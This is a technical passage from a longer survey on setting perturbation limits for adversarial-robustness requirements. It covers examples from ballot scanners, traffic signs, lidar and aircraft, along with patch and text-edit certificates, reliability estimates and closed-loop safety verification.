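This way of choosing ε makes sense for comparing training methods, which was the study's purpose, because every model might fail at a much larger ε and every model might pass at a much smaller one. It has a serious flaw as a basis for a safety requirement, because a more fragile model gets a smaller ε. In the larger collections, for example, deeper trees were easier to attack and so produced lower limits. A manufacturer could therefore meet such a requirement more easily by starting from a worse model.

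The chosen epsilon may not even carry over to another model of the same type. Gerlach and colleagues later trained new random forests on the same datasets and tested them at the chosen limits. For card payments, accuracy fell from 77% to 10%, so the attack success rate was 87% instead of 10%. For census records, the attack success rate was about 1%.

### Measured noise and the attacker's reach

A safety requirement should reflect how the input can actually change, and engineers can measure accidental changes. Suppose they photograph a fixed scene many times with a small camera that produces 3,072 colour values, and find that each value varies independently around its average with a standard deviation of 2 steps. To cover all the values in 999 out of 1,000 images, the L∞ limit has to be about 10/255. The L2 limit for the same noise is about 0.45. The noise therefore exceeds the conventional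 CIFAR-10 limit for L∞ (8/255) but not the one for L2 (0.5).

Adversarial robustness at these limits would guarantee that the noise does no harm, but protecting against random noise requires much less. Siedel and colleagues recommend testing with the corruptions an application is known to face.

For deliberate changes, the limit has to come from a hazard analysis that establishes who can alter the input, at what point, and what would stop them. The election study comes closest to this. Kamal and colleagues assume the attacker knows the classifier completely, because US voting standards bar manufacturers from keeping their specifications proprietary. They also assume the attacker can alter the ballots only through the printer, before voters receive them. The changes must therefore be small enough that voters don't notice them, which is why the panel's judgement can serve as ε.

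The study also shows that a requirement has to state where in the system ε applies. Kamal and colleagues calculated perturbations on a computer, printed them, and scanned the paper. Printing made the L∞ attack at 16/255 ineffective against two of the four classifiers, whose accuracy rose from 0% on the digital images to 100% on the scanned ones. Attacks with an L1 limit of 20 remained more effective after printing, and one classifier's accuracy was about 50% both before and after.

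Printing and scanning changed the L∞ perturbations by a root-mean-square error of 0.062 per pixel, or about 16/255. The largest change to any pixel is at least as large as the root-mean-square change, so ordinary printing typically alters some pixels by at least the attacker's limit, and probably by several times as much. An L∞ requirement of 16/255 at the printer would therefore be too small to cover the differences between the intended image and the one that reaches the classifier.

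A hazard analysis can also establish how many successful attacks a system can tolerate. Suppose 50% of voters choose candidate B, 49% choose candidate A, and 1% leave the race blank. On a compromised ballot, the classifier detects a mark for A. A blank vote then becomes a vote for A, and a vote for B becomes a double vote, which officials discard in the case Kamal and colleagues analyse. Each compromised ballot reduces B's lead by 0.51 votes on average, so an attacker needs to compromise about 2% of the ballots (0.01/0.51) to erase that lead.

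This assumes that every perturbation works. If the attacker controls the printing of 10% of the ballots, the perturbations have to fool the classifier on about a fifth of those ballots to erase the lead. An election authority could therefore require that attacks at the chosen ε succeed on far fewer than a fifth of the bubbles. Overall robust accuracy would not be enough to check this, because a classifier with 50% robust accuracy may read every filled bubble correctly and still read every attacked blank one as a vote.

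The assumptions behind this approach may be wrong. An attacker may find another way into the system, or a new printer may reproduce fine noise better. The analysis also takes more work than adopting a published number. But other people can check each assumption, and engineers know which changes to the system would require a new ε.

### Six bases, one dataset

For CIFAR-10 under L∞, the different bases lead to very different values:

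| Basis | Value of ε | Where the value comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor precision | 1/255 | Rounding to 8 bits |
| 10% attack success on an ordinary network | at most about 1.5/255 | Attack distances on CIFAR-10 |
| Benchmark convention | 8/255 | Earlier papers |
| Human perception | roughly 8/255 to 16/255 | Ratings of other images |
| Class separation | 27/255 | Closest pair of images from different classes |
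| Measured noise or hazard analysis | none | CIFAR-10 has no camera, user or attacker |

The value for attack success is an estimate. The ordinary network that Siedel, Gupta and Morozov attacked had a mean attack distance of 1.3/255. If attacks up to ε succeed on only 10% of images, the other 90% have attack distances of at least ε, so the mean is at least 0.9 × ε. For this network, ε is therefore at most about 1.5/255. Attacks on the most robust model on RobustBench succeed on about 20% of correctly classified images at 8/255, so the same 10% target would allow a much larger ε for that model.

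The largest epsilon in the table, 27/255, is 27 times the smallest and is too large to use. Changes of 25/255 were enough to mislead people about what an image shows, so the ball of radius 27/255 around an image can contain such changes too. A model that kept the same prediction throughout that ball would sometimes be wrong because of its robustness.

Sensor precision and changes of the true class are most useful for setting lower and upper limits on ε. A required ε below 1/255 would not cover rounding, and one above the point where people start to see a different object would require the model to misclassify some inputs. Between these limits, the required value has to come from an analysis of the system and its surroundings. A standard could prescribe a number instead, but whoever wrote it would have to do the same analysis for every system it covers.

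Engineers also need to set the required ε before they see the test results. If the analysis of a ballot scanner shows that an attacker could print noise at 16/255, but the best available classifier withstands only 4/255, lowering the requirement to 4/255 would let the classifier pass without making the election any safer. The engineers would instead have to protect the printer, have people check a sample of the ballots, or use a different method of counting.

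## Which real attacks fall outside a ball of radius epsilon?

Even a carefully chosen ε can exclude an attack that matters, because some of the easiest changes to make are very large under the usual norms. A sticker of 5 by 5 pixels covers only 2.4% of a 32 by 32 pixel image, but an attacker can set its 75 colour values to anything. The table compares a sticker that turns a black area white with a faint change to the whole image and with one-pixel sideways shifts of two images.

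| Change to a 32 by 32 colour image | L∞ | L2 | L1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every value moves by 8/255 | 0.031 | 1.74 | 96.4 |
| A 5 by 5 sticker turns black to white | 1 | 8.66 | 75 |
| One-pixel shift, image with a single black-white edge | 1 | 9.80 | 96 |
| One-pixel shift, image of one-pixel black and white stripes | 1 | 55.4 | 3,072 |

The sticker changes the image by 32 times the usual L∞ limit of 8/255 and 17 times the usual L2 limit of 0.5. Raising ε to include it doesn't help, because the L∞ ball would need a radius of 1, which contains every possible image. The L2 ball would need a radius of 8.66, which also allows every colour value to change by 40/255, and changes of 25/255 can already mislead people about what an image shows.

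L0 describes the sticker better because the sticker changes only 75 of the image's 3,072 values. But an L0 limit of 75 also allows changes scattered all over the image, whereas the sticker has only 784 possible positions. A proof for the L0 ball would therefore have to cover far more perturbations than a sticker can produce.

A one-pixel shift can be an even larger perturbation than the sticker. If the image has one vertical edge between black and white, the shift flips a column of 32 pixels, changing 96 colour values by the full range. If the image has black and white stripes one pixel wide, every value flips, which is the largest possible distance between two images of this size. A person would hardly notice either shift. *Is current research on adversarial robustness addressing the right problem?* (2022) makes the same point about slight rotations.

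Networks often react to a shift. *Shift-tolerant Perceptual Similarity Metric* (2022) cites an experiment by Azulay and Weiss in which moving the image by one pixel changed a classifier's top prediction for 30% of 1,000 images. Small whole-pixel shifts are easy to test, because there are only 49 ways to move an image by up to three pixels in each direction. *Alias-Free ViT* (2025) also tests vision transformers on shifts in steps of a sixth of a pixel, though no finite set of steps covers every possible position.

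### Changes that need a different limit

Stickers and shifts belong to a larger group of changes for which a norm is a poor measure of size:

| What changes | Why a small norm ball misses it | A more natural limit |
|---|---|---|
| One patch of the image | A few values change completely | Area of the patch |
| Position or viewpoint | The content moves to other pixels | Pixels, degrees or metres |
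| Light and weather | Most values change together, often by a lot | Density of haze, strength of blur |
| Sensor returns | Measurements appear or disappear | Number of points, width of the affected angle |
| Text and table entries | Letters and categories have no small changes | Number of edits |

Lidar measures distances by timing the reflections of laser pulses. An attacker can fire a laser at the sensor to add false points or make real ones disappear. The resulting scan may have more or fewer points than the original, so the attack doesn't fit a definition that adds a small δ to a list of fixed length. According to *SLAMSpoof* (2025), early attacks added a few hundred points, while newer ones can falsify 99% of the points across an angle of 83 degrees, or remove almost all points across 80 degrees.

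*ATLAS* (2026), a benchmark with more than 460,000 simulated attacked lidar scans, grades attacks by the number of added points (from 100 to 1,000) or by the width of the angle in which points disappear. *SoK* (2025), a survey of sensor attacks, traces how missing points can lead to a collision. For a collision to happen, the attacker has to keep up the attack close to the target, and the car has to trust the lidar over its other sensors.

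### Do small perturbations match what attackers do?

Justin Gilmer and four co-authors began the main dispute over norm balls in 2018 with *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*. They found that well over fifty papers on defences used nearly the same rules. The attacker receives a randomly chosen input and may change it only within a small norm ball. Gilmer and colleagues compared these rules with what attackers can do in practice and distinguished five levels of freedom:

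- The change must be impossible to notice. They found no convincing real example of this.
- The content must survive. Someone who illegally streams a boxing match can crop the picture to evade a copyright filter, and the viewers won't mind.
- The input must not look suspicious. A banned visitor can wear a disguise to fool a face-recognition camera, as long as the guards see an ordinary face.
- The input must do a certain job. Spam has to deliver its advertisement and malware has to run, but the attacker can write either from scratch.
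- Anything goes. A thief trying to unlock a stolen phone can show it any object.

An attacker who wants a car to miss a stop sign can cover the sign with a bag or knock it down. Either is easier than computing a subtle perturbation and works in any light and from any angle.

Gilmer and colleagues also tried a less restricted attack on the MNIST network that Mądry and colleagues had trained to resist L∞ changes of 0.3. Altering only the background, which left the digits clearly readable, reduced the network's accuracy to 0%. Drawing a line across a digit at a random angle also made the network misclassify it, typically within six attempts.

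An attacker may not need a perturbation at all. In a test set attack, the attacker submits ordinary inputs until the model gets one wrong. A defence that lowers accuracy on unperturbed inputs makes this attack easier.

Co-author Ian Goodfellow disagreed with this last point in a separate passage of the paper. He argues that security depends more on how easily an attacker can find and repeat an error than on how many errors there are. FGSM finds an error for most inputs to an undefended network, even though the errors it can find make up a vanishingly small share of all possible inputs. Some loss of clean accuracy may therefore be worth accepting if attackers are common enough.

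### The case for keeping the norm ball

Defenders of norm balls mostly accept that real attackers aren't confined to them. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) concedes that robustness in a norm ball doesn't imply robustness to realistic attacks, but argues that a model that isn't robust in a norm ball almost certainly isn't robust to realistic attacks either. Croce and colleagues likewise call robustness to small perturbations necessary but not sufficient.

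This argument is sound if the attacker can make every change in the ball. Someone who can edit the image file can, so a model that fails in a small ball also fails against that attacker. Someone with a sticker can't change the pixels around it, and in the ballot study, printing made some L∞ attacks useless. For attackers like these, failure in the ball is a warning sign but doesn't prove that they can succeed.

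Passing the test is also weak evidence of robustness to other kinds of attack. *Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training* (2025) reports tests of image classifiers against twelve kinds of attack. A model trained against L2 perturbations kept 84.0% accuracy under L2 attacks, but only 5.3% under an attack that slightly distorts shapes. A model trained against L∞ perturbations had 43.5% accuracy under the distortion attack, but the share of images it classified correctly under all twelve attacks was only 13.2%.

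A second defence of the norm ball is that it makes a good controlled test. A researcher needs the correct label to grade a model on a new image, and within a small ball the original image's label usually still applies. Goodfellow and colleagues proposed the ball in 2014 as a "toy problem" that would be easy to evaluate, hoping that its solutions would also work elsewhere. Gilmer and colleagues reply that the best solutions mostly optimise performance on the test itself and don't seem to generalise.

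How well distance indicates whether two images should share a label depends on the norm. *Defense Against the Dark Arts* (2018) gives the example of a handwritten 7 and a 9 that are only 3.21 apart under L2. Changing each of an image's 784 pixels by 0.3 moves it 8.4 under L2, though the digit usually stays readable. Under L∞, the 7 and the 9 are 0.996 apart and the changed image is only 0.3 from the original, so L∞ is the better norm for assigning labels here.

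*Is Certifying ℓp Robustness Still Worthwhile?* (Mangal, Leino and colleagues, 2023) adds that norm balls are useful inside proofs about other changes. The rotated versions of an image don't form a norm ball, but the rotation angle is a single number that researchers can limit to an interval. They can then use much of the mathematics developed for norm balls.

Mangal and colleagues doubt that anyone can write down a formal rule for when two images have the same content. A second network could judge this, but an attacker might fool both networks at once, which would make the proof worthless. If Mangal and colleagues are right, a proof needs a narrower limit, such as a maximum angle, area or number of edits. Such limits address part of Gilmer and colleagues' criticism, because engineers can compare them with what an attacker or the weather can do.

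### Haze, angles and distances

Paterson, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *DeepCert*, use ε for the amount of haze, contrast change or blur. For haze, they mix each pixel x with a haze colour C:

x′ = (1 − ε)x + εC.

Haze with ε = 0 leaves the image unchanged, and haze with ε = 1 turns it into a solid block of colour. White haze with ε = 0.1 already changes a black pixel by about 26/255, three times the usual L∞ limit. But all the hazy versions of an image lie on a straight line, so a verifier needs to search over only one unknown.

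Paterson and colleagues compared two small networks that read speed limit signs. The table gives the smallest change that caused an error on three of the images:

| Image | L∞, network 1A | L∞, network 1B | Haze, network 1A | Haze, network 1B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.002 | 0.006 | 0.623 | 0.525 |
| 52 | 0.006 | 0.010 | 0.830 | 0.654 |
| 114 | 0.002 | 0.002 | 0.451 | 0.225 |

On images 4 and 52, network 1B withstands larger L∞ changes than network 1A but less haze. On image 114, the two networks have the same L∞ result, but 1A withstands twice as much haze. A buyer who chose between them by L∞ radius could therefore pick the one that performs worse on a foggy road.

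These proofs cover only small networks and uniform haze, whereas real haze gets denser with distance. For blur, contrast and larger networks, Paterson and colleagues relied on tests at selected strengths, which could miss errors at strengths in between. In their results, one class of speed-limit sign seemed almost immune to haze, but only because the two most accurate networks assigned a solid block of haze to that class. A car using either network would detect that speed limit even when its camera showed only haze.

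*Lipschitz Optimization for Formal Verification of Homographies* (Durand, Gariel and colleagues, 2026) handles changes in viewpoint by limiting how far the camera turns or moves. If the object is flat, like a traffic sign, geometry gives an exact formula for how its image changes. As the camera turns, each pixel's value follows a curve. The method encloses every curve between straight lines, using a Lipschitz constant to ensure that the curve never crosses them. A verifier then checks the network on all images between those bounds. A norm ball large enough to hold the same views would also contain many images that no camera movement could produce, and the proof would usually fail on those.

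One certification method was applied to a network that helps pilots decide whether to continue a landing by telling them if the runway is visible. The method certified only 16% of test images for camera movements of up to 10 cm, and 1% for rotations of up to 1 degree. An aircraft on approach moves much farther than 10 cm between video frames. The network had no robustness training, so these figures don't show what a better-trained one could achieve.

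Robustness quickly becomes harder to certify as the angle grows. For an MNIST network and a camera turning sideways, the share of images certified fell from 76% at 1 degree to 25% at 5 degrees and zero at 10. For traffic-sign networks, Durand and colleagues certified no images at up to 5 degrees or 1 metre. The verifier ran out of time on 178 of these problems, so some predictions may still be robust.

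The method assumes a flat object, a known lens and an unobstructed view. The experiments change only one angle or distance at a time, so they don't cover a camera that turns and moves at once, or a change in light. Aircraft makers are working on similar proofs. *Certified geometric robustness* (Cohen, Ducoffe and colleagues, 2026), by a team from Airbus and the French aerospace laboratory ONERA, verifies networks against rotation, scaling, shearing and translation of the image.

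### Certificates against patches

A patch certificate applies to any change an attacker makes within a limited area of the image. *Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training* (Saxena, Verma and colleagues, 2026) certifies road signs with PatchCleanser, which covers parts of the image. For a 5 by 5 patch on a 32 by 32 image, it uses 36 masks of 9 by 9 pixels, which overlap so that at least one completely covers the patch, wherever it is.

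To certify a clean image, PatchCleanser applies each mask alone and each pair of masks, 666 combinations in all, and checks that the network gives the correct label each time. If an attacker then adds a patch, the mask that covers it removes every trace of the attack, so the network gives the correct label whatever second mask PatchCleanser adds. If another mask leaves the patch visible and the network gives a wrong label, adding the covering mask restores the correct one. A wrong label therefore changes under at least one second mask, and PatchCleanser uses this difference to choose the correct label.

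The defence certified only 4.8% of road signs when it used an ordinary ResNet-50, because a mask over the centre can hide the digits of a speed limit. Saxena and colleagues then trained the network on masked images, which raised certified accuracy to 60.0%. Accuracy on clean images was 93.7% with the defence, compared with 99.2% for an ordinarily trained network without it. The defended network was 85.7% accurate against patches computed for each image. That attack targeted the network without its defence, so a better attack could lower accuracy further, but no single patch of the permitted size could lower it below 60.0% on the test images.

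The guarantee covers one square patch on 2.4% of the image, but Eykholt and colleagues used more than one sticker on their stop sign. With 36 masks, protecting an image against two patches requires combinations of up to four masks, which raises the number of network runs from 666 to 66,711. The proof also assumes that nothing outside the patch changes. *The Unseen Adversaries* (2026) tested ten ImageNet classifiers and found that patches combined with natural noise did more damage than patches alone.

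Patch certificates are also hard to use on the road, because checking one requires a clean image with a known label, and a car has neither while driving. *PatchDEMUX* (2025), which extends these certificates to images with several labels, uses certification only for evaluation.

*MRCert* (Zhou, Wei and colleagues, 2026) shows why replacing the correct label with the network's own prediction isn't enough. If a patch has changed the prediction on an image that was certifiable before the attack, the mask that covers the patch changes it back. The predictions then disagree, so the program can't certify the image. MRCert uses up to four masks to determine whether the image contains a patch, and can also certify the recovered label. On ImageNet, with patches 16 pixels wide, it reached a certified accuracy of 35.1% on attacked images, while the leading earlier masking method certified none. It still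 assumes that each image contains at most one patch.

### Counting edits to text

Adding one letter at the start of a text moves every later letter by one place, much as a one-pixel shift moves an image. Comparing the two texts position by position would then find differences almost everywhere. The Levenshtein distance avoids this by counting the fewest single-character insertions, deletions and replacements needed to turn one text into the other. For example, "brake" and "break" are two edits apart.

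Abad Rocamora, Chrysos and Cevher (2025), in *Certified Robustness Under Bounded Levenshtein Distance*, calculate a Lipschitz constant for the margin under this distance. They divide the margin by the constant to get a certified radius, as with images, and round it down to a whole number of edits.

On AG-News, a collection of news texts sorted by topic, their best classifier had a clean accuracy of 74.8%. Its certified accuracy was 38.8% for one edit and 13.9% for two. For one edit, the researchers could try every possible change, up to 85,686 per text, and found that the exact robust accuracy was 62.1%. The certificates therefore miss more than a third of the robust predictions, but each takes about a hundredth of a second to compute, compared with 29 seconds for trying every edit.

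Limiting the classifiers' Lipschitz constant also reduced their clean accuracy, from about 87% to 67% on SST-2, a set of short film-review sentences. The method works only for small convolutional networks that read one character at a time. Most current language models are transformers that read tokens, which are chunks of several characters, and Abad Rocamora and colleagues don't know how to bound the effect of an edit on how the text is split into tokens.

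Other researchers use smoothing, which also works with larger models. *AdaptDel* (2025) deletes random parts of the text instead of adding Gaussian noise, and its certificates cover insertions, deletions and replacements. *CluCERT* (2025) certifies language models against a limited number of changed tokens, but it compares texts position by position, so its limit doesn't suit insertions. Certificates for one kind of edit may not extend to another. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) finds that replacements are the worst case for one deletion-based certificate because they combine the effects of a deletion and an insertion.

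For tables with yes-or-no entries, *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* suggests counting the changed entries instead of measuring the largest change. It also points out that malware only has to keep working, so an attacker's changes to it may not need to be small.

A limit on edits also doesn't guarantee that the meaning stays the same. "The runway is now clear" and "The runway is not clear" are one edit apart, and a classifier that gave both the same label would count as robust to that edit but would mislabel one of the sentences.

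## How does robustness at single inputs count as evidence that a system is safe?

A robustness certificate covers one input and the ball of radius epsilon around it. A claim that a car or an aircraft is safe concerns every input it will receive in service and what the rest of the system does with the model's outputs.

Certificates for test images almost never apply to later inputs. A new photograph falls inside the L∞ ball of radius 8/255 around a CIFAR-10 test image only if it matches that image to within eight 8-bit steps in all 3,072 colour values. But the test images are useful as a sample. If a model gives correct, certified predictions on 6,000 of 10,000 randomly drawn images, it will do so on about 60% of future images from the same source, give or take a percentage point. However, images in use may come from a different source, and an engineer can't work out how many accidents to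 expect from a certified accuracy of 60%.

### Weighting failures by use

Reliability engineers describe how people will use a system with an operational profile, the probability distribution of the inputs that it meets in use. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing the Reliability of Deep Learning Classifiers Through Robustness Evaluation*, combine this profile with robustness measurements to estimate λ, the probability that a classifier gets its next input wrong. They divide the possible inputs into small cells and add up

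λ = p₁λ₁ + p₂λ₂ + … + pₘλₘ,

where pᵢ is the probability that the next input falls in cell i and λᵢ is the failure rate within that cell.

Here is an invented case with only three cells:

| Cell | Share of inputs | Failure rate | Contribution to λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear daylight | 0.9 | 0 | 0 |
| Rain | 0.09 | 0.0001 | 0.000009 |
| Low sun | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.0001 |

The total is 0.000109 errors per input. A camera that delivers ten images a second produces 36,000 an hour, so the classifier makes about four errors an hour. Low sun accounts for 92% of the errors but only 1% of the inputs. If the car moves to a region where low sun is twice as common, the number of errors nearly doubles without any change to the model.

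The average also leaves out how the errors are spread over time. Four isolated bad frames may do no harm if the tracking software drops an object only after six misses in a row. But an average of four errors an hour could mean 40 in a row every ten hours, which would make the tracker drop the object. Zhao and colleagues assume that successive inputs are independent, but frames from a moving camera are not.

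If an attacker can choose the cell, the average error rate no longer measures the risk. An attacker who shines a lamp into the camera to imitate low sun raises the error rate to 360 an hour. One who can also choose the exact input can cause an error every time, because any cell with a failure rate above zero contains inputs that the model gets wrong. Against that attacker, the rain cell is no safer than the low-sun cell. Only the daylight cell offers protection, and only if its failure rate of zero has been proved.

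### Where the estimates come from

Zhao and colleagues make each cell smaller than the class separation r, which is half the smallest distance between examples of different classes, so all points in a cell should have the same correct label. They estimate the operational profile by placing a smooth bump at each recorded input and adding up the bumps. They estimate a cell's failure rate by running the classifier on random points in the cell and counting the errors.

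Counting errors requires the correct label. If a cell contains recorded examples, the method applies their label to the whole cell, or sets the failure rate to 1 if their labels conflict. If a cell is empty, the method treats the classifier's most common prediction there as correct, so a classifier that is wrong throughout the cell gets a perfect score for it. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that this rule fails in regions where the classifier does worse than random guessing, and that people might have to label those regions.

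Their results suggest that the problem is real. The first three rows of the table are for artificial data with two input values.

| Data | Test error | Average failure rate, all cells equal | λ, weighted by use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Points from an industry challenge | 1.80% | 0.30% | 0.49% |
| Sparse points | 8.00% | 0.80% | 0.83% |
| Dense points | 0.79% | 0.47% | 0.52% |
| MNIST | 2.35% | 10.7% | 3.7% |
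| CIFAR-10 | 8.53% | 23.8% | 23.4% |

If the test points follow the operational profile, the test error is also an estimate of λ, so the second and last columns should roughly agree. They differ by a factor of almost ten for the sparse points and 1.5 for the dense points, which leave fewer cells empty. Zhao and colleagues take the low failure rates as a sign that the classifiers are robust, but hidden errors in empty cells would produce the same pattern.

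The confidence bounds also look too narrow. For the challenge data, the published upper bound on λ is 0.4899%, barely above the estimate of 0.4891%. The stated formula gives this bound only if the figure listed as a variance is really a standard deviation. If it is a variance, the bound is about 0.9%.

Image spaces have too many cells to examine them all. With a cell radius of 0.1, the range of each colour value is divided into five intervals, so the CIFAR-10 image space has 5^3,072 cells, a number with 2,148 digits. Zhao and colleagues therefore trained a second network to compress each image to 8 or 16 numbers, estimated the profile in that smaller space, and measured failure rates only in the most probable cells.

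In *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, Dong, Huang and colleagues (2021) extend the method. They draw a random sample of images, measure the failure rate in a ball around each, and weight the results by the profile. For CIFAR-10 the ball has an L∞ radius of 0.1, about 25/255, and they assume that every point in it is equally likely. Few cameras add that much noise to every frame, and the assumption leaves out rain and glare, so the estimated failure rate is for images that are noisier and less varied than those the system will meet.

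The weighted estimate can still show a drop in reliability that a robustness score would miss. Dong and colleagues trained a sign detector for a small wheeled robot with and without adversarial training. The adversarially trained detector was more robust, but its average precision on unperturbed images fell from 0.98 to about 0.81, and the reliability estimates indicated that the training may have made the robot less reliable overall. Adversarial training did improve estimated reliability on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and a simulated underwater vehicle.

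Testers can use the profile to decide where to look for errors. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Detecting Operational Adversarial Examples for Reliable Deep Learning*, warn that searching for any adversarial example can use up the testing budget on inputs that almost never occur in use. They propose searching for adversarial examples that the system is likely to encounter. This makes sense for accidental failures, but an attacker may deliberately choose inputs that are rare in normal use.

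### Tolerating a small share of failures

A single adversarial example in a ball is enough to make a robustness proof fail. In *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness*, Webb, Rainforth and colleagues (2018) consider this too strict for many applications, since some risk is acceptable in most of them. They measure the probability that a random input from a chosen distribution violates a requirement. If all points in an ε-ball are equally likely, this probability is the share of the ball on which the model is wrong.

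Small shares are hard to measure by plain sampling. If n random points produce no failure, a tester can conclude with 95% confidence only that the share is below about 3/n. Showing that it is below one in a billion takes three billion runs of the network. Webb and colleagues use a technique called multilevel splitting, which approaches the failures in stages:

1. Draw 10,000 random points from the ball and score each by how close the model comes to an error.
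2. Keep the 10% that come closest, and copy them until there are 10,000 points again.
3. Move each point around at random, rejecting any move that takes it further from an error than the cut-off in the previous step.
4. Repeat until the cut-off reaches actual errors.

Each full round corresponds to a factor of 0.1, so a share of one in a billion takes about nine rounds.

Multilevel splitting was tested on a small network that predicts whether two cars will collide. Verifiers had already proved or disproved 500 properties of this network, finding counterexamples to 172. Multilevel splitting found counterexamples to the same 172 and to none of the others, typically in about three seconds per property. Plain sampling with ten billion points took about three minutes and missed eight of the 172.

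However, an estimate of zero does not prove that there are no counterexamples. In one experiment, Webb and colleagues treated any share below about 10⁻¹⁰⁹ as zero. The linear classifier with 3,072 weights of ±0.01 would pass this test even though an attacker with ε = 8/255 can flip its prediction, because the inputs that do so make up less than 10⁻¹⁷⁹ of the ball. Webb and colleagues accept that when there is a capable attacker, the distance to the closest counterexample may matter more than how common counterexamples are.

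In *ε-weakened Robustness of Deep Neural Networks*, Huang, Yang and colleagues (2021) turn the same idea into a pass-or-fail test. They use ε for the tolerated share of failures in a ball, not the size of a perturbation. They prove that deciding exactly whether a network passes is NP-hard, so they sample random points and keep the probability of wrongly passing a network at 0.1%.

The two kinds of robustness can differ greatly for the same network. For a small CIFAR-10 classifier, a verifier could usually prove robustness only for L∞ changes below 2/255. Yet for 70% of the images, the classifier was still right on more than 99.9% of the surrounding ball of radius 18.5/255. A manufacturer could truthfully quote either radius, but a buyer would be badly mistaken to treat the larger one as protection against attackers.

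A tolerated share of errors of 0.1% isn't necessarily small. If every frame contained fresh noise drawn from the whole ball, a camera recording ten frames a second would produce up to 36 errors an hour. The right limit depends on how many errors the rest of the system can handle safely.

Safety also depends on which errors the system makes. Huang and colleagues show noisy images of a car, one of which a network labels as a truck and another as a plane. A self-driving car will probably avoid a truck just as it would a car, but it may not be prepared for a plane on the road. They therefore allow a set of acceptable labels, such as car, truck and minivan, and count only predictions outside the set as failures. They consider this extension unsuitable for ordinary robustness, but a verifier can also try to prove that no point in a ball gets a label outside a given set.

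McCoppin, Dawson and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness with Expected Viable Performance*, add up a classifier's accuracy over increasing perturbation sizes and stop where it falls below the minimum the application needs. With a minimum of 70%, a model trained on perturbations up to an L2 size of 0.5 scored higher than models trained on larger ones, which were more accurate mostly at sizes where accuracy was already below that minimum. Unless someone has measured how often each size occurs, the score weights all sizes equally and so isn't a probability of failure in use.

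### What errors in noise imply about the nearest error

Measuring how often random noise causes errors is much easier than finding a robustness radius. Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, show how one relates to the other. Suppose that Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ causes errors on a share μ of the noisy copies of an image. If the decision boundary is flat, the L2 distance from the image to the nearest error is

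d = −σΦ⁻¹(μ).

With noise of σ = 0.1 and an error rate of 1%, the distance from the image to the nearest error is 0.23. On a CIFAR-10 image, this noise has a typical length of 5.54, so a typical noisy copy is about 24 times as far from the original image as the nearest error is.

This is the formula for the certified radius in randomized smoothing, with p = 1 − μ. That radius is a distance within which the smoothed classifier's prediction is guaranteed not to change, but here the formula predicts the approximate distance to the base classifier's nearest error.

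Ford and colleagues checked the prediction on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet networks. For each image, they found the noise level that gave a 1% error rate, then searched for the nearest error with PGD. Most results were close to the formula's predictions, though the formula can be far off for a single image. One ImageNet network labelled 0.1% of the noisy copies of a panda picture "miniature poodle", from which the formula predicts that the nearest error is at a distance of 0.246. An attack aimed at that label succeeded at 0.189, but an attack aimed at any wrong label succeeded at 0.024.

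By the same formula, the error rate in noise at σ = 0.1 must fall to about one in 3.5 million to move the nearest error out to 0.5, the usual L2 limit for CIFAR-10. A few thousand noise tests can't confirm a rate that low. Extrapolating from common errors to rare ones is also risky, since Sutton and colleagues found that errors in strong noise were far more common than they would be with a flat boundary.

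For images that are already noisy, Ford and colleagues give a bound that holds for any shape of decision boundary. If noise with standard deviation σ causes errors at a rate μ below one half, at least half of the noisy images lie within −σΦ⁻¹(μ) of an error. So if a camera's noise has σ = 0.1 and causes errors in 1% of frames, no defence can keep most frames more than 0.23 from the nearest error unless it also reduces the error rate in noise.

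However, a low error rate in noise doesn't guarantee a large radius. *Classifier-independent Lower-Bounds for Adversarial Robustness* (2020) describes a result under which adversarial examples can exist even for a classifier that makes no ordinary errors. The MNIST network that Mądry and colleagues trained is an exception in the other direction, because it resists small perturbations better than an ordinary network but does no better in noise. Noise tests take little compute and work best as a warning that a defence may be ineffective. When Ford and colleagues tested several published defences that had only masked the gradients, none reduced the errors in noise.

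They also found that adversarial training made a CIFAR-10 network better at handling noise and blur but worse at handling fog and changes in contrast. Under the strongest contrast change, its accuracy was 55%, compared with 85% for an ordinary network. Whether such training makes a vehicle safer could therefore depend on its operational profile, including the weather where people drive it.

### From a stable prediction to a safe manoeuvre

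Even a correct model can be part of an unsafe system, as the ACAS Xu collision-avoidance networks illustrate. Their inputs describe the positions, headings and speeds of two aircraft, and their output is one of five steering decisions, such as a hard left turn. The standard benchmark has ten properties, each restricting the advice in a certain range of situations. Verifiers can now settle every problem in this benchmark.

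A network can violate one of these properties without causing a collision, because its next piece of advice may still correct the course. Webb and colleagues overstate the connection when they describe violations as events that cause collisions. A network can also satisfy a sensible property and still cause a collision. Suppose a property requires a hard turn whenever another aircraft is close ahead. A network that alternates between hard left and hard right every second satisfies this property at every input, but the aircraft keeps flying almost straight ahead.

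To rule this out, a proof has to cover the closed loop, in which each decision moves the aircraft and so changes the next input. The verifier starts with a set of possible positions and finds all the advice the network could give there. It then calculates where the aircraft could be a moment later and repeats the process from those positions. The system is safe for as long as no set contains a collision.

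Such proofs need assumptions about how fast the aircraft turns, how promptly it follows the advice and what the other aircraft does. They are much harder than proofs about single outputs, because each overestimate carries over into the next step. If every step makes the set of possible positions 10% wider than necessary, after 60 steps it is about 300 times too wide and probably includes collisions that can't happen.

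*Certifying Safety in Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial Perturbation Attacks* (Wu, Sibai and Vorobeychik, 2022) applies closed-loop reasoning to perturbed camera images. Its simulated car uses one network to estimate the positions of other vehicles from an image and a second to choose an action from those positions. An attacker may change every image by up to ε. The method certifies a value of ε for which no sequence of such changes can cause a collision or a near miss within a fixed number of decisions.

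For each image, the method bounds the positions that the first network could output for any input in the ε-ball around it, then finds every action that the second network could output for those positions. It simulates each action and repeats the analysis from each resulting situation, producing a tree of possible futures. If the tree contains no unsafe state, the method tries a larger ε. Otherwise, it returns the last ε that passed.

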